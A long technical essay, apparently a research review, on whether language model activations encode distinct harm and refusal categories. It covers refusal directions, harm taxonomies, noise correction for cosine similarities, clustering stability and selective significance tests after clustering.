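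The shared baseline matters less here than it does for cosine similarity. K-means uses distances, and a shared component cancels out when we subtract one direction from another, but only if it has the same length in both. Suppose two fraud subcategories have the same residual but shared components of length 2 and 4, giving (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 0), while a drug subcategory is at (2, 0, 1). The two fraud subcategories are 2 apart, but the first is 1.41 from the drug subcategory. K-means would tend to group the first fraud subcategory with the drug one, and the clusters would reflect how strongly each set of questions differed from Alpaca.

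### Seven categories with 1,000 prompts each

Maruyama and Pace used a hundred times as many prompts per category in their technical report on how harm directions develop during training. They examined 39 copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points, from the untrained network to the final chat model. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection with 14 harm categories. They used the seven most common: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category they computed a harm direction at layer 15, again using Alpaca for the harmless prompts.

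The directions were similar but distinct. Those for drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were fairly close together, the one for privacy was furthest from the rest, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between. This arrangement changed little from the middle of the main training phase onwards, so it doesn't look like the noise in Shah and colleagues' clusters, although the copies of the model all came from one training run and were given the same prompts.

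The shared baseline could still explain why privacy is the outlier. Privacy prompts may differ less from Alpaca's everyday instructions, which would give privacy a smaller shared component. In the earlier example, if one category's shared component had length 1 instead of 3, its cosine similarity with the others would fall from 0.9 to 0.67, even though its residual would be no more unusual than theirs. Comparing the directions after removing the shared component would show whether this explains the privacy result.

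The untrained copy helps show how much of the result could come from shared vocabulary. Its weights are random, so it can't have learned anything about harm, but prompts that share words still get similar activations. Some of the arrangement of the seven categories was already visible in this copy. Maruyama and Pace also measured how well each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, using the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUROC was very high almost from the start of training. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the AUROC dropped from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories in the early copies. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained copy, so the rewording must have left some superficial cue in place.

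Training adds some structure. The AUROC on the rewritten prompts was high in the copies trained to follow instructions, and the similarities between categories changed most between the untrained copy and step 100,000. But part of the apparent structure of harm categories in the final model was there before training, which results from the final model alone would not have shown.

### How taxonomies divide harm

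A score near zero could also reflect a fault in the taxonomy. *SalamahBench* (2026) notes that there is still no full consensus on how to define safety categories. The existing definitions also serve purposes that have little to do with how similar two requests are. Bhardwaj and colleagues took CatQA's categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, which is why CatQA treats political campaigning and tailored financial advice as kinds of harm alongside child abuse.

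Harm taxonomies like CatQA's have overlapping categories, so a model that grouped the following examples sensibly would disagree with CatQA. CatQA lists weapons under illegal activity and weapon making under physical harm. It also puts cybercrime under illegal activity but makes malware a separate category. Its sample question for financial fraud, a subcategory of economic harm, is about identity theft, which is a subcategory of fraud and deception. Questions about creating a fake social media account appear under hate, fraud and political campaigning.

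*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories, many of them named after types of crime. MLCommons wants them to become an international standard for industry, academia and regulators. One broad category, nonviolent crimes, covers fraud, theft, arson, drug offences, illegal firearms and hacking, while CatQA spreads these over several categories. The categories in an earlier version, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), were meant to be mutually exclusive. In the 2025 benchmark, one response can belong to two categories, for example if it endorses violence against a racial group.

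Practical needs also shape the categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) merged AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven, partly because some had too few public examples to train a classifier on.

| Request about | CatQA | *AILuminate* | da Cruz Filho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Illegal activity, or malware | Nonviolent crimes | Illicit acts |
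| Fraud | Economic harm, or fraud and deception | Nonviolent crimes | Illicit acts |
| Terrorism | Hate, harassment and violence | Violent crimes | Physical harm |
| Nerve gas | Physical harm | Indiscriminate weapons | Physical harm |
| Defaming someone | No category of its own | Defamation | Hate and defamation |
| Investments | Tailored financial advice | Specialized advice | Harmful advice |

Taxonomies can also classify harms by different criteria. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorted benchmark categories into eight groups by the mechanism or target of the harm, so breaking into a computer is separate from violating someone's privacy without technical means. Translating labels from one scheme to another is unreliable. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine datasets under 15 categories and relabelled the whole collection because mapping the old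 labels directly introduced errors.

Many definitions don't describe requests. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. It found that 104 concern what the model produces, 25 what the user intends and 15 the user's own situation. The other 30 were too loosely defined to classify. All 12 AILuminate hazards concern the model's response. For example, financial advice is acceptable if it includes a suitable disclaimer. A model has no obvious reason to represent an ordinary question about investments as harmful when the violation would be omitting the disclaimer from the answer.

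Some mismatch is therefore inevitable, but overlapping categories can't explain a score as low as Shah and colleagues'. Suppose a model sensibly groups weapons with physical harm, cybercrime with malware, and financial fraud, employment scams and investment scams with fraud, and otherwise follows CatQA. The adjusted Rand index is still 0.82. For the score to be close to zero, the model would have to organise harm very differently, such as by severity or method, or the measurement would have to be mostly noise. Noise is the simpler explanation, given that there were ten questions per probe.

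A good match would need just as much care to interpret, because prompts about different harms use different words. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, clustered the prompts of five safety datasets with a small text-embedding model. They found six clusters, which a language model labelled with familiar categories such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. No chat model had to judge or answer the prompts, so these clusters describe the prompts themselves.

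Even those clusters may partly reflect how the datasets were made. Many of the privacy prompts came from a dataset by the company Gretel, and many of the self-harm prompts came from another dataset, WildGuardMix. Half of the prompts in each of these two datasets are longer than 700 characters, while the median lengths in the other three are between 55 and 136. Prompts in a "privacy" cluster could therefore be grouped together partly because they are long and come from the same company. Bennion and colleagues reported a silhouette score of 0.47, but they calculated it after reducing the data with UMAP or t-SNE and chose among several settings partly by that score.

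MLCommons similarly clustered AILuminate's own prompts. K-means on text embeddings produced 13 clusters, and GPT-4 named them after the benchmark's hazards, using at least two of the names twice. Suppliers had written the prompts specifically for each hazard, so it isn't surprising that the text alone roughly reproduced the taxonomy. A match between a chat model's activations and a taxonomy is informative only if it is closer than the match a text embedding achieves on the same prompts.

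## Eleven kinds of refusal and the stability of their directions

Shah and colleagues did not train a second set of probes on new questions, which would have shown how much of the mismatch with CatQA was noise. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated their directions many times from different samples of prompts. Their groups are kinds of refusal, only some of which differ in the kind of harm.

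### Eleven directions in Gemma 2

A model should decline the requests in all eleven groups. Four groups come from SORRY-Bench: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two more safety groups come from the benchmarks WildGuardMix and XSTest. The other five come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should decline for various reasons. One of the five contains harmful requests. The other four contain requests that a model should decline for reasons other than harm, because they treat the model as a person, leave out necessary information, have no definite answer, or ask for something the model can't do, such as transcribing a recording.

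To find each group's direction, Joad and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on 32 harmless requests from the mean on 32 requests in the group. Their main results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, at a template token just before the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that activations this late in the prompt reflect what a model is about to do, so the directions may reflect the coming refusal more than the harm in the request.

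The cosine similarities of the 55 pairs of directions range from −0.06 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues describe 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but only 18 pairs are in that range, while 26 are above it and 11 are below. The directions for the four SORRY-Bench groups, which come closest to being different kinds of harm, are among the most similar. Their cosines with one another run from 0.73 to 0.92, and the highest is between hate speech and crimes.

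Hierarchical clustering of the eleven directions gave the best silhouette score with two clusters. One contains the seven safety and content groups, and the other contains the four groups about capability or missing information. The harmful CoCoNot requests are in the first cluster, so the clusters don't simply follow the benchmarks. Two rules for merging clusters both produce this division, but with three or more clusters they place XSTest differently.

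The choice of harmless prompts probably affected the cosines. Joad and colleagues took them from WildGuardMix for every group except XSTest's. As with CatQA and Alpaca, the CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench directions therefore also reflect differences between collections, whereas the WildGuardMix and XSTest directions each compare prompts within one collection. This may explain why the four groups that aren't about harm have cosines between 0.33 and 0.67 with the SORRY-Bench groups, but only between −0.06 and 0.31 with the WildGuardMix and XSTest groups. The directions for incomplete requests and hate speech may be somewhat similar partly because neither group comes from WildGuardMix.

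### Correcting a cosine for noise

A direction's reliability is the cosine between two estimates of it made from different prompts. We need it to interpret the cosine between two groups, because each direction is estimated from only a few dozen prompts, and random errors lower the cosine between estimates. If two estimates of the hate speech direction had a cosine of 0.5, then a cosine of 0.5 between hate speech and another group would be no evidence that the two groups differ.

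Suppose a true direction has length 1 and each estimate adds an error of squared length e², at right angles to everything else, as random errors nearly are in thousands of dimensions. Two estimates of this direction then have a cosine of 1 / (1 + e²), which is the reliability. The errors shrink the cosine between estimates of two different directions in the same way, and we can undo the shrinkage by division:

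corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

*Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* credits the formula to Spearman, who published it for correlations in 1904. If the observed cosine is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.7, the corrected cosine is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. If both reliabilities are 0.5, the corrected cosine is 1, and the two directions may be identical.

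The reliabilities in Gemma are far higher. When Joad and colleagues redrew the 32 requests and 32 harmless prompts, the average cosine between repeats ranged from 0.975 to 0.990 across the eleven groups. Correcting for this noise raises an observed cosine of 0.5 to only about 0.51, and the 0.92 between hate speech and crimes to 0.93. Some of these reliabilities are a little too high because the repeats shared prompts. The hate speech and advice groups have only about 50 requests each, so any two draws of 32 have at least 14 in common. But even with reliabilities of 0.9, the correction would raise 0.5 to only 0.56, so this kind of noise can't explain the differences between the directions.

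A split-half estimate avoids the overlap. The researcher randomly splits the prompts in half, computes a direction from each half and takes the cosine between them, usually averaging over many splits. Because each direction uses only half the prompts, the result understates the reliability of a direction computed from all of them. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses the standard adjustment, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the split-half value. This formula follows from the model above, since doubling the number of prompts halves e². A split-half value of 0.7 becomes 0.82. If the observed 0.5 came from directions based on all the prompts, the corrected cosine is 0.61 instead of 0.71.

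The correction can also go wrong in ways that more splitting won't fix. It assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) states when deriving a version of the formula. Directions that share their harmless prompts break this assumption, and the correction then raises a cosine that was already too high even further.

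Very low reliabilities can make the formula unusable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) simulated measurements with true reliabilities as low as 0.2. In a sizeable share of the low-reliability runs, the product of the two estimated reliabilities was zero or negative, so the formula could not be applied. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which measures how much individual components of a model matter, calls an effect unresolvable if its split-half correlation is below 0.3. A weak association with such an effect is not evidence that there is no association. Similarly, a low cosine between two poorly estimated harm directions is not evidence that the true directions are dissimilar.

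### Whether the same clusters come back

The equivalent of reliability for clusters is how well two partitions agree. In a split-half test, the researcher clusters each half separately, then assigns the prompts in one half to the nearest cluster centres from the other. The adjusted Rand index measures how well these assignments match the clusters originally found in that half. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws as many prompts as the set contains, with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37 percent are missing. The researcher clusters many such samples and compares the clusterings on the prompts they have in common.

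*Clustering of Transcriptomic Data for the Identification of Cancer Subtypes* (2018) describes consensus clustering, which clusters the data many times, records how often each pair of items ends up together, and then clusters the items again using these frequencies as similarities. If two fraud requests share a cluster in 95 of 100 runs, and a fraud request and a drug request do so in 5, the boundary between fraud and drug requests is in nearly the same place every time. Frequencies around 50 would mean that the boundary moves from run to run. The same method could be applied to the eleven refusal directions, with fresh draws of 32 prompts in each run. Given the directions' high reliabilities, the division into two clusters would probably recur.

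But clusters can recur without being the right ones. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory for k-means, which looks for the centres that minimise the mean squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. If there is a single best solution, a version of the algorithm that always finds it will give the same answer on every large sample, whether or not the researcher has chosen the correct number of clusters. If several solutions tie for best, as in perfectly symmetrical data, the answer will vary from sample to sample even when the number is correct.

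One of von Luxburg's examples has three round clusters, at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). If k-means has to find two clusters, it must merge two of the three. Merging two clusters that hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the points, and whose centers are d apart, adds w₁w₂d² / (w₁ + w₂) to the mean squared distance. With equal shares, merging the top two adds 16.7 and merging the left two adds 32.7. K-means nearly always merges the top two, so the result is stable even though it is wrong. If the top right cluster holds 60 percent of the points and the others 20 percent each, the increases are 15 and 19.6. The algorithm sometimes merges the top two and sometimes the left two, depending on where it starts.

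If the three clusters were requests about hacking, fraud and self-harm, a researcher could repeatedly find one "computer and money" cluster and one "self-harm" cluster, and conclude that the model has only two categories. Asking for too many clusters is easier to detect. With two real clusters and three centres, k-means splits one of the clusters, and which one depends on the starting centres. Von Luxburg expects all this to hold only when there are few clusters, nearer 10 than 100, and each is compact enough for a centre to represent it.

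Clustering results can be stable even when the data has no clusters. *Truecluster* points out that k-means with four centres tends to give similar results from run to run on points spread evenly over a square, because the square's shape favours dividing it into quarters.

Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, propose adding a second condition to stability, that no cluster should contain a stable split. In the example with three equal clusters, the merged cluster fails because it splits into the same two parts every time. The square also fails, because each quarter is a smaller square that k-means can quarter again. Their index is the stability of the whole clustering minus the average stability of splits inside the clusters, weighted by cluster size.

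To test stability, they add random noise to the points instead of resampling, and raise the noise gradually until the structure disappears. They argue that resampling a large data set changes the k-means solution too little to be informative. This is less of a problem with the few hundred prompts common in safety research. The second condition is more awkward for harm categories because it favours the finest stable level. If a model separated fraud from violence, and phishing from identity theft within fraud, the index would penalise the broad fraud cluster even though it is real.

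### Prompts from other writers

Resampling one prompt set can't reveal an artifact of that set, because every resample contains the artifact. A random half of AdvBench will include about 12 of its 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, and they will still form a tight cluster. If near-duplicates fall on both sides of a split, the two halves will also agree more with each other than with fresh prompts. Separately written prompts lack these copies and templates, so testing on them can reveal the artifact.

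Joad and colleagues' appendices show that resampling from one pool of prompts can make a direction look much more reliable than comparing it across datasets. They computed a direction from a training pool of 11,872 harmful requests that the model had refused and 8,048 harmless ones it had answered. They also drew 32 prompts of each kind from this pool 100 times, and the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original. But directions from the pool had an average cosine of only 0.70 with a direction computed from XSTest, whose prompts were written by different people.

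Changing the collection of prompts can affect the direction more than changing the kind of harm. The directions for the general safety groups from WildGuardMix and CoCoNot have a cosine of 0.66, compared with 0.92 for hate speech and crimes within SORRY-Bench. This gap isn't necessarily all due to writing style, because the two safety groups may cover different harms and the harmless prompts favour agreement within SORRY-Bench. Changing the collection also doesn't always have such a large effect, since CoCoNot's harmful requests have cosines of 0.81 to 0.89 with the four SORRY-Bench groups.

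Using the 0.70 as a reliability in the correction formula would be a mistake. Johnson (1950) showed that when two versions of a test aren't equivalent, their disagreement lowers the reliability but not the correlation the researcher wants to correct, so the corrected value comes out too high. Here, the observed 0.92 between hate speech and crimes would become 1.31, above the maximum of 1 for a cosine. Both directions come from SORRY-Bench, so differences between collections did not lower their cosine. It is better to report agreement across collections as a separate number.

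The eleven directions might also differ because the groups of prompts cover different topics. Joad and colleagues had a language model label every prompt by subject and sorted the labels into 18 domains. The largest, violence and weapons, accounts for 12 percent of the prompts. The politics and law domain appears in all eleven groups, and technology and health each appear in ten. They conclude that topic alone can't account for the differences between the directions. But a topic can appear in every group and still be much more common in some than in others, and directions computed as differences between means will reflect that imbalance.

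In a more direct test, they had a language model rewrite each group's prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then steered Gemma with the resulting direction on 50 harmful prompts. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities gave a direction that raised the number of answers citing the model's nature or limits from 6 to 26. Three rewrites toward safety refusals raised the number of those refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and the other two rewrites had no measurable effect. This is some evidence that the directions depend on the reason for refusing, but most of it comes from one of the six rewrites.

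### Similar refusal rates, different wording

Joad and colleagues tested steering with each of the eleven directions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. If the directions represented separate decisions, their effects might have been very different from one another.

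The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because differences between directions can't appear when a model refuses everything. At a moderate steering strength, Gemma refused between 38 and 82 percent of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in Qwen-7B-Chat, one of the two other models, where it left refusals of harmful prompts at 50 percent, the level without steering.

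The steered models' responses varied more clearly. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reason given in each refusal. When they steered Gemma with the direction for unsupported requests, all the refusals cited the model's limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76 percent treated the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3, where even the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led most often to safety refusals. For all seven safety and content groups, safety was the most common reason in all three models. This classification therefore doesn't show whether the hate speech and crime directions produce different refusals.

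Geometry explains how different directions can have similar effects. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 each extend 0.87 along the line midway between them, so a strong push along either one also moves the activation far along that line. This shared part may drive the decision to refuse, while the rest affects the wording. Joad and colleagues also found that the directions rely on many of the same sparse features (simpler components that a separate network extracts from activations), with any two groups sharing 731 to 977 of their top 1,000. They report 878 to 893 features common to all eleven groups, but this can't be right if some pairs share fewer. Removing directions had less uniform effects, which suggests that refusals over harm and refusals over capability or missing information depend partly on different components.

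Finding clearly different directions for two kinds of harm therefore doesn't establish that a model judges them differently, because the directions may only reflect different wording in the refusals it is about to give.

### Two positive controls

A positive control tests a method on a difference known to exist, to show whether the method can detect it. Refusals for different reasons are suitable because the difference is visible in the model's answers. Two studies from late 2026 provide such controls.

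Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals over missing knowledge with refusals over safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, the user asks how to find the phone number of a character in a novel, a resident of the user's building, the Library of Congress or the building's management office. A model should decline the first because there is no such number and the second because of privacy, but it can answer the other two. Each refusal direction therefore has its own harmless prompts on the same topic, whereas the directions in Joad and colleagues' study shared a baseline.

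In six models, the knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals had an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals. Cosine similarity can't show this difference because it is symmetric.

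Son and colleagues then repeated the analysis in Qwen3.5-9B with 125 matched sets built separately from XSTest. The cosine between the two directions was 0.76, compared with 0.78 for the original prompts, and the asymmetry remained. Resampling can't replace this kind of replication, which shows that the angle recurs with different prompts. A full test would also compare the safety direction from one prompt set with the safety direction from the other.

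*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for the two categories had a cosine similarity of 0.25, but this is hard to interpret because each direction came from only ten prompts per category. Two methods of computing the harmful direction from the same prompts gave results with a cosine similarity of only 0.68.

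The steering results are stronger evidence. Without steering, Gemma declined most questions about itself, usually by describing itself as a language model. Adding the harmful direction to these questions raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, and the model still refused. Random directions of the same size gave frequencies of 1.13 to 2.16. The word list includes stock phrases like "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects a switch from one stock refusal to another. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests changed the wording much less.

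Both studies compare harm with something other than harm, which is easier than distinguishing one kind of harm from another. If the true cosine between hate speech and crimes is about 0.93, as in Joad and colleagues' data, estimates with a reliability of 0.7 would have an average cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for two estimates of the same direction. A study with so little data per category could detect the difference between ignorance and danger but miss the difference between hate speech and crime.

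## Significance tests after clustering, from single-cell biology

Joad and colleagues chose their eleven groups of prompts before computing any directions, but the sub-clusters in Qwen2-1.5B came from the activations, and ordinary significance tests fail for groups found this way. Biologists have the same problem when they measure the activity of many genes in individual cells, cluster the cells, and want to know whether a cluster is a cell type or an artifact of the clustering algorithm.

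### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The calculation assumes that the researcher chose the groups without looking at the data, but a clustering algorithm uses the data to pick the groups that differ most.

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cut them at the median. The upper half has a mean of about 0.80 and the lower half about −0.80. The cut also makes each half narrower than the whole, with a standard deviation of about 0.60. The t statistic, which divides the difference in means by its standard error, is

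t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

Values above 2 usually count as significant, and 13 corresponds to a p-value far below one in a billion, even though there is only one population.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace warnings about this practice, often called double dipping, back to the 1940s. They also simulated its effect on 90 percent confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. The intervals contained the true difference only 37 percent of the time when the data had no real groups, but 91 percent of the time when the groups were very distinct, because the algorithm then finds nearly the same groups in every sample. The error is therefore worst when the groups may not be real, which is when a researcher most needs the test.

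### The selective test

Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, correct the p-value for how the researcher found the clusters. They assume that each observation is a true mean plus random noise. Their null hypothesis is that the average true mean is the same in both clusters. The corrected p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, that the cluster centres would be at least this far apart, considering only data sets in which the algorithm would find these same two clusters.

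To make this calculable, they hold almost everything fixed, including the shape of each cluster and the direction from one centre to the other. Only the distance φ between the centres varies, as if someone were sliding the two clusters together or apart. Then:

p = P(φ ≥ observed distance, given that φ is in S)

S is the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters. Without the restriction to S, φ would be distributed as σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × χ_q, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n₁ and n₂ are the cluster sizes, and χ_q is the Euclidean length of a vector of q independent standard normal values, one per dimension.

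In the bell-curve example, σ is 1 and the factor in front of χ_q is 0.2, so a distance of 1.60 would be extremely unlikely without the restriction to S. The draws on either side of the cut are only 0.025 apart on average, and moving the halves together by more than that mixes them, so a cut at the median gives different clusters. S therefore starts at about 1.575. About 37 percent of distances above 1.575 are also above 1.60, so the p-value is 0.37. If the halves were another 0.2 apart, the p-value would be below 0.0001.

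S is hard to find. For several common kinds of hierarchical clustering, Gao and colleagues show that each squared distance the algorithm compares is a quadratic function of φ, so S is the set of φ values that satisfy a long list of quadratic inequalities. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, do the same for k-means. They require every point's cluster assignment to match the original run at every step of the algorithm, not just the last, because the algorithm can reach the same final clusters in a huge number of ways. The test remains valid with this extra condition but is less likely to detect real differences.

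Both tests assume that the observations are independent, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that its variance is known. The basic version also assumes that the variance is the same in every dimension, but both papers extend the test to other known noise patterns.

### Cells of a single type

Both teams first simulated data without any groups (2,000 and 3,000 data sets per setting, with 150 points in up to 100 dimensions). The selective p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The teams then used blood cells whose types earlier researchers had determined, so they could build control data containing only one type.

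| Data | Clusters | Ordinary test | Selective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: 600 memory T cells | 3 | All p below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70 |
| Gao and colleagues: 200 cells of each of three types | 3 | All p below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | All p below 10⁻²⁷ |
| Chen and Witten: 1,000 memory T cells | 5 | All p extremely small | No p below 0.05 |
| Chen and Witten: 400 cells of each of five types | 5 | All p extremely small | All p extremely small |

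The ordinary test gave the same result whether or not the data contained distinct cell types, while the selective test gave different results in the two cases. A similar control for harm would use several hundred varied requests about one narrow topic, such as phishing. If a method also finds significant clusters in that set, the clusters it finds in a mixed set of harmful requests may not correspond to kinds of harm.

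A large selective p-value is weak evidence that there are no groups. Gao and colleagues also clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length. In three pairs of clusters, the two clusters contained different species and looked well separated, but the p-values were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. In each case, the clusters could not move much closer together before the algorithm stopped finding them, so the test had little power.

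### Splitting the sample

The usual remedy for double dipping, forming a hypothesis on half of the data and testing it on the other half, fails with clusters. The second half has no cluster labels until the researcher assigns them, and the assignment uses the same measurements as the test. If we cut 50 draws from the bell curve at their median, then sort 50 new draws by the same cut, the two new groups are again about 1.60 apart and the t statistic is about 9. Gao and colleagues point out that even a separate data set doesn't help.

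An alternative is to split each observation in two instead of dividing the observations into two sets. If x has noise of variance σ², we can generate a random number ε with the same variance and use x + ε for clustering and x − ε for testing. When the noise follows a bell curve, the two versions are independent, so clusters that exist only in the noise of one don't reappear in the other. But this requires knowing σ. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) cites a proof that no such split exists for a single observation when the variances and correlations are unknown.

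Linear probes can give the same false reassurance. Suppose a researcher clusters activations with k-means, trains a probe to predict the cluster labels, and finds 99 percent accuracy on held-out prompts. K-means puts an activation x in the cluster with centre c₁ rather than c₂ if x is closer to c₁, which is the case when

2(c₁ − c₂) · x + |c₂|² − |c₁|² > 0

This is the form of a linear probe, w · x + b. The boundary between any two k-means clusters is therefore flat by construction, and a probe with enough training data can learn it even if the activations have no separate groups. In the bell-curve example, a probe trained on the 100 labelled draws would classify about 99 percent of new draws correctly. The accuracy shows that the probe has recovered the rule k-means used. To learn anything about harm, the researcher needs labels that didn't come from the activations, such as harm categories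 people assigned to the requests.

### Assumptions that fail for prompts

A model's activation for a given prompt normally doesn't vary, so the noise in these tests comes from the choice of prompts. The tests assume that the prompts are independent draws from a larger population. Near-duplicates, which are common in AdvBench, break this assumption. If a group of 50 prompts consists of five sets of ten near-duplicates, its mean is about as uncertain as the mean of five prompts, and the usual formula gives a standard error about three times too small.

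*Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (González-Delgado, Deronzier and colleagues, 2023) shows by simulation that ignoring such dependence produces too many false positives, and that the problem grows with the number of dimensions. The paper extends the selective test to dependent observations, with protein structures in mind. The extension is simplest when every pair of observations is equally correlated. Duplicate prompts don't fit that pattern, because they are strongly correlated with one another and hardly at all with other prompts. For other patterns, the researcher generally has to either know how the observations depend on one another, or know the correlations between dimensions and estimate the dependence. Removing the duplicates is easier, and it is necessary anyway, because even a valid test would declare a cluster of duplicates significant.

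The variance causes more trouble. Clustering makes the spread within each cluster too small to give a good estimate. In the bell-curve example, we would estimate a standard deviation of 0.60 instead of 1, and the selective test would then give a p-value below 0.05 in about a third of samples instead of 5 percent. Using the spread of the whole sample avoids these extra false positives but can make the test miss real differences. If there are two real groups of equal size, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with means 6 apart, the whole sample has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Simulations in *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (Yun and Barber, 2023) show both problems.

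They solve this by testing the ratio of the variation between the two clusters to the variation within them, which cancels out the unknown σ. This requires a stricter null hypothesis, that all points in both clusters have the same true mean. On penguin data, their test gave a p-value of 0.0045 for two clusters of different species, compared with 0.13 when they used the spread of the whole sample. However, the test assumes equal variance in every dimension. False positives increased when one of two dimensions had twice the variance of the other, or when extreme values were more common than in a bell curve. The equal-variance assumption is unrealistic for activations, which vary far more in some directions than in others.

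Chen and Gao's test allows any pattern of variances and correlations between dimensions, without estimating it, and keeps the stricter null hypothesis. In their simulations, an ordinary test rejected a true null hypothesis in 85 to 100 percent of cases, while theirs rejected it at the intended rate. The test requires the two clusters together to contain more observations than there are dimensions. For language model activations with 4,096 dimensions, that means more than 4,096 prompts, but safety datasets usually have a few hundred. A researcher would first have to reduce the activations to perhaps 20 dimensions, preferably with a PCA computed on other prompts so that the reduction doesn't depend on the data being tested.

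The test also assumes that prompts are independent and that every group has the same spread. Either assumption could be wrong here. For example, requests for bomb-making instructions may vary much less than requests for help with fraud.

A simpler way to meet the original assumptions may be to whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has equal variance. Chen and Witten did this with their cell data. However, González-Delgado and colleagues show that whitening can change which clusters the algorithm finds, so the test may no longer apply to the clusters the researcher originally saw.

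Choosing which clusters to compare after seeing them also uses the data a second time. For example, a researcher with five clusters might test only the most distinct-looking of the ten pairs. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (Yun and He, 2024) provides a single test for several pairs and corrections for some ways of choosing pairs after seeing the clusters.

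### Different means without a gap

Even if every assumption held, a significant result would show only that the clusters' true means differ. Suppose a model represents requests on a scale from mild to severe, with their true positions spread evenly over a range ten times the standard deviation of the noise. If we split 100 such requests at the median, the selective p-value, calculated as in the bell-curve example, is below 0.05 in about 80 percent of samples. Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct, because the severe requests do have a different mean from the mild ones, but there is no gap on the scale between the two groups.

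Handwritten digits may be a real example. Chen and Witten divided 1,500 images of the digit 0 into six clusters. Most selective p-values were modest, and the small ones were mainly for pairs of clusters whose average images looked quite different. People write zeros in different shapes, and those shapes may well blend into one another. When Chen and Witten clustered a mixture of the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8, every pair of clusters differed significantly, although in one cluster only 62 percent of the images showed the most common digit.

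Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, look for a gap directly with the dip test, which measures how far a variable's distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak. An equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width has two peaks only if their means differ by more than two standard deviations. At 2.5 standard deviations, the density midway between the peaks is still about 87 percent of the density at the peaks, so the dip is hard to detect.

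Hivert and colleagues got very different results when they tested penguin data for differences in means and for gaps between clusters. They divided 333 penguins into three clusters that nearly matched the three species, and compared each pair of clusters on four body measurements. The means differed significantly in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the dip test showed a gap in only two. When they clustered only female penguins of a single species, ordinary t-tests showed differences in 9 of 12 comparisons, and the dip test showed no gaps.

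The dip test examines one variable at a time, which is a serious limitation for activations. Hivert and colleagues note that a difference of one standard deviation, repeated over 50 variables, can separate two groups clearly even though no single variable has a visible gap. Projecting the activations onto the line between the two cluster centres would combine these small differences. But the projection can create a gap of its own. If we randomly divide 100 points from a featureless round cloud in 4,096 dimensions into two equal groups and project them onto the line between the group means, the groups end up about 13 standard deviations apart. (The effect is weaker for real activations, whose variation is concentrated in fewer directions.)

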